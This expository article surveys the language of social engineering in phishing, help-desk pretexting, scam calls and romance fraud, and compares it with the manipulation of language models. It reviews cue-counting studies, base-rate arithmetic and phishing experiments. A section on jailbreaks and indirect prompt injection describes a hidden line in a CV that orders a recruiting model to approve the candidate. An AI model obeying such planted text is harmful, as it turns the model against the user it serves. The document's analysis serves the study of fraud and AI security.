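# Linguistic signatures of social engineering in human fraud and in the manipulation of language models

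## Social engineering, model manipulation and linguistic cues

Social engineering means deceiving or persuading a person or an AI model into doing something harmful, rather than breaking software. The term comes from computer security, where it long applied only to human targets. One definition in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *social engineering* is an attempt to trick someone into revealing information, such as a password, that helps in attacking a system.

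Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are now also targets of social engineering. They take requests in ordinary language, and many work as agents that read email, browse the web and act on what they find. Someone who wants to misuse such a system can try to persuade it, often with invented jobs, claimed permissions and sudden deadlines that a fraud investigator would recognize. The questions of how closely this language resembles that of human fraud, and whether it can reveal an attacker, fall between two fields that developed separately, the study of fraud and deception and the security of AI models.

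### Phishing, pretexting and scam calls

Phishing is social engineering by email. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) describes it as a technique that gets the recipient to do something useful to the attacker, such as clicking a link to a fraudulent website or downloading a malicious attachment. *A Temporal Analysis of Persuasion Principles in Phishing Emails* (Zielinska, Welk and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with a typical email, which gives the recipient 24 hours to reply before they lose access to their email account. Americans report phishing more than any other online crime. The FBI received over a million complaints of internet crime in 2025, of which 191,561 concerned phishing or spoofing (faking a sender's identity), according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026).

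Pretexting relies on a pretext, an invented identity or situation that makes a request look legitimate. IEEE's *Social Engineering (security)* gives the stock examples of an IT support technician and an auditor, but attackers also pose as ordinary employees. In August 2023, someone phoned the help desk of Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, and claimed to be an employee who could not log in. Clorox later sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran the help desk, alleging that the agent reset the employee's passwords without checking who was calling, then reset the second login check, and over several calls that day also changed the phone number attached to the account. Clorox wants $380 million in damages, according to The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*. Cognizant rejects the blame, saying Clorox had hired it for a narrow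 service and not to manage cybersecurity.

The caller's language in this case is strikingly dull. In the exchange that Insurance Journal (2025) printed from the call transcripts, the caller mentions not having a password and so being unable to connect, and the agent offers to provide one. The caller sets no deadline and uses no threats or flattery. The transcripts are partial and come from one side of a lawsuit, so the caller may have applied more pressure elsewhere in the calls. Still, the deception seems to have worked mainly because the caller brought an ordinary complaint to the people whose job was to fix it.

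The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) says that some of the costliest impersonation scams open with a fake security alert, often in the name of the victim's bank. The caller then persuades the victim to move money to "protect" it. People reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors of all kinds in 2025. Other scammers pose as officials. Complaints to the FBI about impersonation of the US government rose from 17,300 in 2024 to 32,500 in 2025, according to FedAgent's *Cyber Scams Impersonating U.S. Officials Nearly Double in 2025*. Some of those callers used AI-generated voice messages. AARP, the American association for older people, also warns of calls in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in distress.

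### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

Attacks on models come in two main forms, which differ in the attacker's relation to the system. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. NIST (2025) classifies it as a kind of direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the system's main user and types to it directly. A user who invents a profession to obtain dangerous instructions is attempting a jailbreak and using a pretext, as the Clorox caller did. Not every jailbreak is social engineering, though. Some are odd strings of characters found by computer search, which neither deceive nor persuade in any sense that a student of fraud would recognise.

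In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in a web page, email or file and waits for an AI agent to read it on someone else's behalf. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in their CV that orders the system to approve them for interview, and the model treats it as an instruction. The recruiter, who is the user, is the victim rather than the attacker. OpenAI classes prompt injection as a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI, though the hidden line in the CV doesn't flatter or hurry anyone. It deceives through its placement, which lets the candidate's text pass for the recruiter's.

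### Why a model can be addressed like a person

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, say that nobody knows exactly why persuasion works on models, but they offer the explanation they consider most plausible. Developers first train a model to continue text, using enormous quantities of human writing in which people defer to experts, return favours, keep to what they have already agreed and go easier on members of their own group. The model learns these patterns along with the grammar. Developers then refine the model with feedback from human raters, who reward answers that seem polite, helpful and cooperative. This refinement makes the model more useful, but on this account it also reinforces the tendency to give in to social pressure.

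The account is a conjecture about causes, and an experiment showing that models respond to a claim of authority does not by itself confirm it. It does help explain why an attacker might try tactics on a model that work on a clerk.

Another reason is how these applications are built. The developer writes standing instructions for the model, known as the system prompt. The user adds a question, and the application may add a web page or the contents of an inbox. The software joins these into one sequence of text, and the model computes a likely next token (a word or piece of a word), adds it and repeats. According to David C, the model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions. Developers can train it to favour the system prompt, or can mark outside material as data, and both measures help, but neither builds the distinction into the underlying technology.

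*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares prompt injection to a weakness in the telephone network, which once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling. The network fixed this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel. Databases have a comparable fix for SQL injection, in which an attacker enters a command in a form as if it were ordinary data. Language models have no such separation, and David C doubts that they will ever get one as complete. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning something with privileges of its own that an outsider can induce it to use on the outsider's behalf.

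That description would also fit the help-desk agent in the Clorox case, who had the power to reset passwords and used it for a stranger. The comparison is limited, however, because a person does not usually confuse the contents of a document with a request from their employer. A recruiter who found an order at the bottom of a CV to approve the candidate would probably not follow it. A fraudster who targets people has to build a false identity before they will follow an order, while an attacker on a model may sometimes need less pretence.

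### The seven influence principles

Most research on the wording of such attacks, against people or models, borrows its categories from the American psychologist Robert Cialdini. He listed six principles of influence for many years before adding a seventh, unity, so older studies of phishing count only six. In the table, most of the honest examples come from *The Science of Persuasion* on Cialdini's website, Influence at Work, and most of the fraudulent ones come from Zielinska and colleagues.

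| Principle | Definition | Honest use | Fraudulent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | People defer to apparent experts and officials | A physiotherapist hangs diplomas on the wall | An email bears an administrator's name or an official logo |
| Commitment | People try to act in line with what they have already said or done | A clinic asks patients to write down their own appointments | A message recalls terms of use that the recipient once accepted |
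| Liking | People say yes more readily to those they like or resemble | Negotiators look for something in common before they start | An email copies the look of earlier, genuine ones |
| Reciprocity | People feel obliged to return favours | A waiter brings a mint with the bill | A "helpful" warning about an account invites the reader to update their details |
| Scarcity | People want more of what is rare or about to run out | An airline announces the end of a route | A message sets a 24-hour limit |
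| Social proof | People look to what others like them are doing | A shop displays customer reviews | A message refers to what other customers have done |
| Unity | People favour those who share an identity with them | A university asks its graduates for donations | A caller poses as a family member |

Nothing in the middle column is sinister, and Cialdini recommends the principles to anyone with an honest case to make. In *Principles of persuasion in social engineering and their use in phishing*, Ferreira, Coventry and Lenzini found three lists of principles commonly applied to frauds and scams, including Cialdini's. The lists overlapped enough that they proposed a merged version.

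Researchers apply these definitions differently, which affects any comparison between studies. Zielinska and colleagues classify a 24-hour ultimatum as scarcity and a stated penalty for not complying as authority. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of how AI agents persuade, deceive and coerce one another, treats threats as coercion rather than persuasion. It also reserves the label "social engineering" for appeals to group membership and peer pressure, a far narrower sense than the usual one. The questionnaire that Zielinska and colleagues used assigns spelling and grammar mistakes to liking, apparently because it groups everything about an email's appearance there, so a figure for "liking" in phishing may have very little to do with charm.

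### Form, pressure and request

It helps to distinguish surface cues from influence cues because they are different kinds of evidence. A surface cue is a feature of form, such as a misspelling, an odd greeting or a stock phrase. An influence cue is wording that applies pressure or appeal, such as a threat, urgency, flattery or a claim of authority. The request is what the attacker wants, such as a password, a payment or forbidden instructions.

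The Phish Scale, which Dawkins and Jacobs described for people who run workplace phishing exercises, lists 23 cues, most of which fit easily under these headings. Spelling irregularities, generic greetings and missing signatures are surface cues. Time pressure, threats, appeals to charity and offers that are too good to be true are influence cues. A demand for sensitive information is a request. Other cues, such as a link whose visible address hides a different one, do not involve wording.

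Dawkins and Jacobs define a cue as something that either compels the user to click or alerts them that the email may be a phish. The scale adds both kinds into a single total, although their effects are opposite. An email with eight cues or fewer counts as hard to detect, and one with fifteen or more as easier. A deadline therefore counts toward an easier rating, even if it is the reason the recipient clicks. The scale compensates with a second measure, how well the email's story fits the recipient's work and circumstances. An email with few cues and a story that fits at least moderately well gets the top rating, "very difficult". The scale is for email, but the Clorox call would presumably also rate as hard to detect.

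The three layers also differ in how much an attacker loses by giving them up. Correcting the spelling takes almost no effort. Dropping the urgency may reduce compliance, if the urgency was contributing to it. The attacker can reword the request or split it up, but dropping it means abandoning the attack. These differences matter most with an adaptive attacker, who changes wording in response to the detector.

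### Three ways a cue can carry over

A cue might carry over from people to models in any of three senses. Attackers might use it on both. It might raise the compliance rate in both, meaning the share of attempts in which the target does what the attacker asks. Or it might have diagnostic value in both, meaning that it appears more often in malicious messages than in honest ones. A collection of real attacks can show that attackers use a cue, but showing an effect on compliance requires a controlled experiment, and showing diagnostic value requires a comparison with honest messages, which many phishing studies do not include.

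A linguistic cue can be common in attacks without being persuasive or helping to identify them. Attackers may copy a phrase from one another long after it has stopped working. Zielinska and colleagues suggest that bad grammar may help to identify a phishing email while making it less persuasive. Urgency could easily be effective yet a poor sign of deception, because real tax offices set deadlines and real managers make urgent requests.

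Authority is even harder to detect, because honest people often claim rank, expertise, official status or permission that the text itself cannot prove. The codebook of *Lumen* (2021), a machine-learning system for finding influence cues in text, illustrates its authority label with phrases that cite an autopsy or a set of police data, as ordinary news reports do. *Inter-Agent Influence* defines persuasion more carefully, excluding ordinary politeness and the accurate citing of rules or evidence. That definition seems right, but a detector cannot tell from the text alone whether a claim is accurate. For example, a nurse and an impostor claiming to be a nurse can send a model the same message asking about a lethal dose.

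### Hits, false alarms and base rates

A cue that helps distinguish malicious messages from honest ones can still produce unreliable alarms. A detector's hit rate is the share of malicious messages it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of honest messages it flags. How far to trust an alarm also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all messages that are malicious.

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 messages are malicious, and that a detector has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 95 of the attacks and 999 of the 99,900 honest messages. Only about 9% of its 1,094 alarms are real attacks, so someone who reviews them may well stop looking.

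If *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, the share of alarms that are correct is *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When attacks are rare, this share depends mostly on *f*. Raising the hit rate in the example to 100% would still leave only about 9% of the alarms correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in a hundred to about one in a thousand.

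Single cues do much worse. If urgent wording appeared in 40% of malicious messages and 10% of honest ones, flagging every urgent message among 100 malicious and 99,900 honest ones would catch 40 attacks and 9,990 honest messages. Only about one flagged message in 250 would be malicious, even though these invented figures favor the cue.

The same formula explains how a detector can do well in a test and poorly in use. If half the messages in a test set are malicious, the detector that catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of honest messages is right in about 99% of its alarms. In use, a smaller share of its alarms are right because it reads many more honest messages for each attack.

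## Persuasive language in real scam messages and calls

Many studies have counted influence cues in phishing emails, but very few have counted them in honest emails. The phishing studies also disagree about which principle of influence is most common, and an example message makes the reasons easier to see.

### One message, line by line

The fictional message in the table uses a problem with the recipient's account as its pretext. Akbar (2014), in *Analysing persuasion principles in phishing emails*, found this pretext in 49% of 207 phishing emails, more than any other.

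| Line | Surface cue | Influence cue | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dear valued mailbox user, | Generic greeting | Mild flattery (liking) | |
| 2. Fernhollow University IT Office have notice a fault in your mailbox. | Grammar mistakes | Authority claim | |
| 3. You agreed to our yearly check when you joined. | | Commitment | |
| 4. All staff are now completing it. | | Social proof | |
| 5. Mailboxes not checked by Friday will close. | | Deadline and threatened loss (scarcity) | |
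| 6. Please enter your password on our checking page. | | | A password |
| 7. Thank you for letting us protect you. | | Reciprocity | |
| 8. IT Office | No named sender | Authority claim | |

An attacker could fix the surface cues in a minute. The attacker could also delete every line except the second and the sixth, which would leave a short, polite notice from an IT office, much closer in tone to the Clorox call. The influence cues are weak evidence in any case, because a real IT office could send every line except the sixth.

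Coders can also disagree about which principle a line uses. Akbar would count the fifth line as scarcity, while Zielinska and colleagues would split it between scarcity and authority. Ferreira, Coventry and Lenzini, in their merged list of principles, include scarcity in a broader category called distraction, which covers anything that fixes the reader's attention on a gain, a loss or a strong emotion.

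### Which principles are most common

Akbar started with 8,444 emails that people had reported as suspicious to a Dutch organisation in late 2013, and excluded the 7,756 written in Dutch because Akbar was not proficient in the language. Removing spam, honest emails and duplicates left 207 emails. Akbar found appeals to authority in 96% of these, to scarcity in 41% and to liking in 22%.

The high figure for authority is unsurprising, because Akbar counted a logo, a signature or anything else that resembled a legitimate institution, and most phishing impersonates an institution. Among the 13 emails that did not pose as an existing organisation, the share was only 62%. The figure for scarcity is more informative about how attackers write. Scarcity appeared in 68% of the emails about an account problem, where the sender can threaten to close the account by a deadline, and in 15% of the rest,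 so urgency seems to depend on the sender's story.

Ferreira and colleagues coded 52 emails from their own inboxes and the web, and found that liking was the most common principle of persuasion. But their category combines liking with similarity and deception, and it is hard to imagine a phishing email without deception.

The largest of the hand-coded collections is the 887 emails that Zielinska and colleagues took from warnings posted by three American universities between 2010 and 2015. Two raters filled in a questionnaire about each email, so the results concern specific features more than whole principles. About a third conveyed urgency, and about a third named a consequence for not complying, usually the loss of an account. Only 15% contained a time restriction. Logos appeared in 5%, and about four in five had grammar mistakes.

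Zielinska and colleagues also reported that scarcity and commitment had grown while reciprocity and social proof had declined. A cautious reader would not rely much on these trends. The correlation between urgency and year was 0.09, on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship, and the correlation for grammar mistakes was the same. The archives also cover different years, with Brown University's starting only in 2014, so a change in the mix of universities could produce a trend. The decline in reciprocity is based on a fall in the number of emails that asked for a reply. Links became more common over the same period, which suggests that attackers were changing how they collected information, and perhaps not how they persuaded people.

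Authority ranks lower in more recent work. In *Persuasion and Phishing*, Khadka (2024) coded 200 emails from Millersmiles, an online archive of phishing emails, with 20 from each year between 2014 and 2023. Distraction, deception and "integrity" (a category that includes commitment and reciprocity) each appeared in at least about 170 emails, while authority appeared in 116.

Part of the difference may depend on which part of the email researchers study. Khadka, Ullah and Martinez Marroquin (2025), in *Unmasking persuasion in phishing*, compared subject lines with full texts, again using 200 emails from a ten-year period. The subject lines relied mainly on authority and distraction, while the full emails relied more on deception, distraction, integrity and reciprocity. This makes sense because the subject line has to get the recipient to open the email before the body can persuade them. They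 also report that authority declined over the decade while deception increased, though an average of 20 emails a year is weak evidence of a trend.

These counts don't show whether the common tactics work. Lawall (2025), in *Quantifying Persuasion*, tried to connect frequency with success, using 300 phishing samples from ten types of attack. Scarcity was the most frequent principle but did not significantly predict whether an attack compromised its target. Liking and authority were the best predictors. If this is right, attackers use scarcity more than its results justify. But attacks that sound friendly or official may also be better prepared and better targeted, and a regression on existing attacks cannot easily separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the preparation.

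### Why the counts disagree

Comparing narrow categories and counting emails instead of passages removes some of the disagreement. The table gives the share of emails in which Akbar and Khadka each found a given principle.

| Principle | Akbar, 207 emails | Khadka, 200 emails |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 96% | 58% |
| Scarcity | 41% | 34% |
| Liking | 22% | 49% |
| Consistency | 17% | 34% |
| Reciprocity | 10% | 65% |
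| Social proof | 5% | 4% |

The two agree fairly well on scarcity and social proof, although their emails come from different sources and mostly different years. The 34% figure for urgency in the American university emails is also close. Deadlines and claims about what other customers are doing are both fairly easy to recognise.

The two studies differ most on reciprocity. Akbar looked for messages that would make the recipient feel they owed something in return, such as a bank's warning about suspicious activity. Khadka treated words such as "update" and "information" as signs that the sender was offering the recipient something, and "please", "security" and "dear" as signs of integrity. By that standard, most business letters would also count as highly persuasive. It seems unlikely that phishing emails came to use reciprocity six times as often between one corpus and the other.

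The results also depend on the unit of counting. Khadka's main ranking counts coded passages, and one sentence can receive several codes. Distraction leads authority by almost three to one in passages, but only by about three to two in emails. A long email that keeps repeating its warning can add many passages to the first count, but it adds only one email to the second.

Two people might not code the same email in the same way. Akbar coded alone and called this the thesis's greatest limitation. Zielinska and colleagues report that their two raters agreed on 87% of answers per item, but many of the features were rare, so much of that agreement could be due to chance. Two raters who each marked a feature absent in a random 98% of emails would still agree about 96% of the time. A measure that corrects for chance would better show how reliable the coding was.

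Automated labelling lets researchers study larger samples, but it doesn't settle what the labels mean. In *Cognitive Triaging of Phishing Attacks*, van der Heijden and Allodi (2019) analysed more than 81,000 emails that customers had forwarded to a large European financial company, containing about 1,700 distinct messages. They labelled 99 by hand and trained a topic model, a program that learns which words go with which label, to label the rest. Consistency and scarcity were the most common persuasion principles, while liking and social proof were rare.

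The words the model learned include "all" and "customer" for social proof, "must" for authority, and "debit" for scarcity. These associations are understandable, since the sender in van der Heijden and Allodi's example asks customers to replace their debit cards and threatens a charge after a certain date. But a bank can hardly write to its customers without using these words. The model may therefore be good at describing how phishing emails differ from one another but nearly useless for telling phishing from a genuine letter about debit cards.

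### The missing honest emails

Van der Heijden and Allodi, who were not trying to build a phishing detector, doubt that one based on Cialdini's principles would work well. Advertising and workplace policies use the same principles to influence people. Most of the phishing emails in their data arrived between nine and five, with a peak before eleven in the morning, which is when email marketing services advise their clients to send newsletters.

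Akbar found scarcity in 41% of phishing emails, but the thesis has no matching figure for honest emails. If 5% of comparable honest emails used scarcity, the cue would be about eight times as common in phishing and quite useful. If 30% did, it would be only about 1.4 times as common and nearly useless. The phishing emails alone can't show which is closer to the truth. Akbar recognised the gap and recommended looking for authority in ordinary emails as a next step. Eighteen of the emails that people had reported as suspicious were genuine, which is a small hint of what such a study might find.

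Scam messages have to be compared with genuine messages of the same type. For fake bank alerts, that means genuine bank alerts, including those about real fraud, which are presumably just as urgent. Comparing fake alerts with colleagues' messages about lunch would make urgency look like an excellent sign of fraud, when it might only be a sign that the message is a bank alert.

More recent datasets include honest emails, but they don't yet fill the gap. In *A Two-Stage Deep Learning Framework for AI-Driven Phishing Email Detection*, Tooher and Lallie (2025) found that authority, scarcity and social proof pointed towards phishing, while reciprocity and liking were more common in legitimate mail. This comparison is useful, but they used a language model to generate 2,995 phishing emails instead of collecting real attacks, and the dataset deliberately built in Cialdini's principles. The differences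 therefore partly reflect the dataset's design, and criminals may write differently.

Tóth, Bisztray and Dubniczky (2025), in *Constructing and Benchmarking*, collected phishing, spam and legitimate emails, many of them recent and real, and labelled all three groups for emotions such as urgency and fear and for appeals to authority. They do not report how often each label occurs in each group, which would help show whether phishing uses these appeals more than other email does. The labels also come from a language model. In a test on 100 emails, the best of the four models they tried gave exactly the same set of emotional labels as human experts for only 25, although its labels overlapped with theirs much more often. Frequencies calculated from these labels would therefore contain errors, and nobody knows whether those errors are equally common in phishing and legitimate emails.

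### Calls and romance frauds that avoid alarm

Van der Heijden and Allodi suggest that liking and social proof are rare in phishing because a single email has little opportunity to draw on the target's social life. A fraudster who spends an hour on the phone, or months exchanging messages, has much more. Counting cues is a poor way to study these longer exchanges, because the effect of a sentence depends on what came before it.

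Elisabeth Carter, a fraud researcher at Kingston University, uses discourse analysis, the study of how people use language in an interaction. In *Confirm Not Command* (2023), she found that telephone fraudsters gained compliance without alarming their victims. They established a relationship, groomed the victim, and created an expectation that the victim would follow through on what they had begun together.

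A command gives the victim something to resist and may make them ask what right the caller has to issue it. A request to confirm something demands much less. Suppose a caller who claims to be from a bank asks a customer to confirm their name, then asks whether they would like the bank to look into a strange payment. After agreeing twice, the customer has apparently chosen to go ahead but has not yet done anything risky. Refusing the next request would mean interrupting a polite conversation that the customer seems to be helping to direct. Cialdini calls this commitment, but someone searching a transcript for pressure would find little of it.

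The Clorox caller also left it to the other person to propose the next step.

Romance fraud stretches this process over a much longer period. The fraudster pretends to be in love with the victim and eventually asks for money. In *Distort, Extort, Deceive and Exploit* (2021), Carter describes a fraudster balancing romantic and financial talk, since too much talk of money would expose the fraud. The fraudster introduced information early in the exchange for later use, used visceral language and isolated the victim. He or she used a story about health to justify the demands for money, and urged secrecy, supposedly to protect the relationship and the victim's own happiness.

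Carter explains in *Inside Romance Frauds* that an immediate demand for money could frighten the victim away, so the fraudster first has to develop the victim's sense of control. The fraudster is trying to prevent doubts from arising, which is nearly the opposite of using a 24-hour ultimatum in a phishing email to hurry the recipient past their doubts.

*The Language of Romance Crimes*, Carter's book-length study of real messages, follows the shift from romance to requests for money and intimate images, and then to explicit threats. A detector that looked for threats might identify such a fraud with confidence, but after the victim had already sent the money or the pictures. The earlier messages would be much harder to flag, because people who are really in love also talk about their health, share secrets and sometimes ask for help.

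The early stages of romance fraud are worth studying because the losses are large. People in the UK made over 8,000 reports of romance fraud in 2024, with losses of £99.4 million, according to AlphaGalileo's *It's grooming, not gullibility*. That is roughly £12,000 a report. Most victims of fraud never report it.

Carter's work explains how particular frauds succeed, which the email counts cannot do. It does not measure how common each technique is, and like the email studies, it has difficulty comparing scams with legitimate communication, because real banks also ask customers to confirm their names and prefer not to alarm them.

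### Why some scams stay implausible

Some scammers appear to make no effort to be believable. In an advance-fee scam, a stranger promises the victim a fortune and then asks for a payment to release it. The Nigerian prince version has been a joke for decades, yet scammers kept using it. Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley proposed an explanation in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012). Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but each reply leads to a long correspondence. Most people who answer a believable email will become suspicious before they pay, wasting the scammer's time. An absurd story puts these people off at the start, so those who still reply are unusually likely to pay.

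Good targets are rare, so a scammer has the same base-rate problem as a phishing detector. Let *d* be the share of recipients who would pay if the scammer pursued them, *t* the share of these who reply, and *f* the share of everyone else who replies. If each victim brings in a net gain *G* and each wasted conversation costs *C*, the expected profit per email, ignoring the cost of sending it, is *dtG* − (1 − *d*)*fC*. A less plausible story lowers both *t* and *f*. This raises profit when the scammer saves more on wasted conversations than they lose from victims who no longer reply.

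Suppose a scammer writes to a million people, of whom 100 would pay $1,000 each, and every correspondence with someone who never pays costs $20 in labour. A plausible email draws replies from 70 of the 100 and from 5,000 others, so the scammer takes in $70,000, spends $100,000 and loses $30,000. With a ridiculous email, only 40 of the 100 and 200 others reply, and the scammer makes a profit of $36,000.

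The argument contradicts the usual assumption that an obvious scam is an incompetent one. However, it is a model of incentives and does not show that scammers reason this way. They may simply copy old scripts, and the scripts that waste less time could stay in use longer even if no one understood why.

Herley's argument should fail wherever a false alarm wastes almost none of the attacker's time or money. A fake login page collects passwords without any correspondence, so its owner has no reason to discourage anybody. Of the American university emails, 80% contained a link and only 11% asked for a reply, so the argument cannot explain most of their grammar mistakes. Carelessness or poor English seems a better guess. The argument also fails when the attacker has chosen the target in advance. Whoever phoned the Clorox help desk needed to convince the people on duty and had nothing to gain by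 putting them off.

Language models could further weaken the reason for turning doubtful people away, because *C* falls if a model can carry on the correspondence. Plausible first messages are also getting easier to produce. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 101 participants in which fully automated, personalised emails got 54% of recipients to click, the same rate as emails by human experts, compared with 12% for a control group. A scammer who could automate both the first message and the correspondence would have little use for the prince story, unless the scam still needed a credulous victim for a later step that software could not handle, such as persuading a suspicious bank clerk to release the money.

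## Experiments on which cues make people comply

It is hard to tell from real attacks which cues work, because the wording of an attack and the preparation behind it vary together. Simulations provide better evidence. Researchers or a company's security staff write harmless phishing emails, send them to people who are not expecting them, and record who clicks the link. If they assign the emails at random, a large difference in compliance rates must come from the emails.

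It is harder to say which part of the email made the difference. In most of these experiments, authority raised compliance more than other influence cues did. But an email that claims authority also contains a story, which may suit some recipients much better than others.

### Authority and urgency at work

Williams, Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace*, analysed nine simulated phishing emails sent to about 62,000 employees of a UK public-sector organisation over six weeks. They rated each email for authority and urgency. According to the summary in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), both cues increased clicking, and authority had the stronger effect.

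Williams and colleagues' study covered 62,000 employees, but for a question about wording, the sample is only nine emails. With so many recipients, the researchers could be very sure that one email drew more clicks than another, but much less sure why. If one of the authority emails happened to concern something staff were already expecting, that could have produced a good part of the effect by itself.

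Williams and colleagues also held focus groups in a second organisation, where employees said they relied on cues such as whether the sender was authentic. The review treats this as a mismatch with the cues that had raised the click rate. The mismatch is awkward because a claim of authority is a claim about who the sender is.

*Spotlight on Phishing* (2021) reports the same result for authority from a much larger set of simulated emails, which employees received during their normal work over about a year. Authority had a more significant positive effect on clicks than any other psychological tactic in the emails.

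In *Response to a phishing attack*, Bayl-Smith, Taib and colleagues randomly sent employees of a financial institution one of five emails, each using a different persuasion strategy, and found that responses varied. Random assignment made the five groups comparable, but with only one email per strategy, a successful authority email might have worked because of the authority claim, the topic or a better subject line. To isolate the effect of authority, a researcher would need many different stories, each in one version with the authority claim and one without it.

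A field experiment that Wright, Jensen and colleagues published in 2014 suggests that the story an email tells can matter a lot. They tried different influence techniques on 2,624 students at a university in the American Midwest. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* reports an average click rate of 13.3%, but 37.3% for an email that threatened the student's course registration. Presumably the threat helped, as did the fact that every recipient was a student with courses to lose. The same email would not work on staff in an accounts department.

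### Influence principles and age

Oliveira, Rocha and colleagues (2017), in *Age-Related Vulnerabilities to Social-Engineering Attacks*, tested whether the most effective principle depends on the recipient's age. They recruited 100 adults aged 18 to 37 and 58 aged 62 to 89, supposedly for a study of internet use, and sent each a tailored phishing email every day for 21 days. A browser plug-in recorded the clicks.

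Each email combined an influence principle with an area of life, such as health, finance or the law. TED's *Why we fall for phishing emails* (2020) describes two of them. One used scarcity, offering a discount on the next electricity bill to anyone who filled in a survey within three days. The other used authority, notifying the recipient of a parking violation.

Authority worked on both age groups. Younger people were also especially susceptible to scarcity, and older people to reciprocity. Legal topics were the most effective for everyone. This makes the authority result harder to interpret, because a legal notice sounds official whichever principle its writer meant to use. A parking fine is also plausible to almost anyone with a car.

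Lin and colleagues (2019), who analysed the same experiment in *Susceptibility to Spear-Phishing Emails*, report that 43% of participants clicked at least once over three weeks. Oliveira's slides for *Cyber Social Engineering and Phishing* (2017) put the probability of a click on any one email at 3.2% for older participants and 2.9% for younger ones. With 158 people and 21 emails each, those rates imply only about 100 clicks. Dividing them among at least six principles and two age groups leaves an average of about eight clicks per combination. The finding that reciprocity works best on older people is therefore tentative.

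The age difference came mainly from older women, but the interaction between age and gender was only just significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.04). In the experiment by Wright and colleagues, women were more likely than men to open the emails but no more likely to click. Lin and colleagues found a clearer difference between age groups over time. Younger participants clicked less towards the end of the three weeks, while older participants did not.

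At the end of the study, participants rated how likely they would be to click on 21 new phishing emails, and mostly thought it unlikely. Oliveira takes this as a sign that people underestimate their vulnerability, since 43% of them had clicked during the study. But the low ratings are consistent with that figure, because a person can be unlikely to click on any one email and still be fairly likely to click on one of many. Someone with a 3% chance of clicking on each email has a 47% chance of clicking at least once in 21, if the chances are independent, so an attacker who keeps sending emails can succeed even if none is very persuasive.

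### An experiment in which authority came last

Omer and Pöhn (2026), in *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques*, got the opposite result for authority. In a laboratory in Munich, they gave 12 people 25 messages each. The messages appealed to authority, curiosity, fear, greed or trust, and came as ordinary phishing emails, personalised emails, text messages, voice messages or pop-up windows. Participants said they would respond to 40% of the greed messages, 33% of the trust messages, 27% of the fear messages, 23% of the curiosity messages and 13% of the authority messages.

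Omer and Pöhn give no confidence intervals. Their rate for authority is based on 8 yeses out of 60 answers. Even if the answers were independent, which they are not because they came from the same 12 people, the 95% interval would be about 7% to 24% for authority and about 29% to 53% for greed. The difference between authority and greed could well be real, but the difference between authority and curiosity could easily be chance.

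The study also tested each factor with only one scenario. The authority message came from a company's chief financial officer, who urgently wanted the recipient to open a financial report and confirm its status the same day. The greed message offered early access to an Amazon sale. Half of the participants were 22 or younger, and apart from using a false name they answered as themselves. Most had probably bought something from Amazon, but few would have received reports from a chief financial officer. Many objected that the authority message had come through the wrong channel or looked fake. Omer and Pöhn attribute the poor result to the scenario and its design.

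The voice messages did badly with every factor, getting four yeses out of 60. But they were recordings in a synthetic voice, so they could not respond to the listener and left out most of what Carter found in real scam calls.

### Fit with the recipient's job

*A Phish Scale* (Steves, Greene and Theofanos, 2019) introduced the NIST Phish Scale, which rates cues and fit separately, and applied it to seven exercises on NIST's own staff. Five used groups of about 70 people in a unit that handled finance and administrative support. The other two, the Valentine and security-token emails, went to about 5,000 people each.

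| Story | Apparent sender | Cues | Fit | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New safety requirement | NIST's director | 7 | High | 49.3% |
| Visits to restricted websites, with a threat of discipline | System administrator | 14 | High | 43.8% |
| Unpaid invoice | Fictitious colleague | 8 | High | 20.5% |
| Voicemail waiting | Voicemail service | 11 | Medium | 11.6% |
| Valentine's card | E-card service | 13 | Low | 11.0% |
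| Online order | Computer shop | 18 | Medium | 9.1% |
| Compromised security token | A "director" of identity management | 12 | Medium | 8.7% |

The three emails with a high fit got more clicks than the other four. The number of cues predicted clicks less well. The warning about restricted websites had 14 cues, more than the voicemail, Valentine or security-token emails, and got about four times as many clicks as any of them.

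The table also suggests that authority adds a lot to a story that already fits but very little to one that doesn't. Two emails combined a high fit with an official sender, and nearly half of the recipients clicked. The invoice fitted just as well but had no official sender, and it got less than half as many clicks. The security-token email claimed to come from a director, but about 43% of the staff had no security token, and this email got the fewest clicks.

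The evidence for this is thin, however. With groups of about 70, the rates could easily be off by ten percentage points, and the invoice email differed from the other two in more than its sender. The published figures for the director's email also contain a mistake, since 39 clicks from 73 people would be 53%, not 49.3%.

Steves and colleagues rated the fit as high partly because of the director's status and the threat of discipline, so their scale does not fully separate influence cues from the story. They also used the click rates from these exercises to set the cut-offs for few, some and many cues, so the same seven emails can't show that the cut-offs are right.

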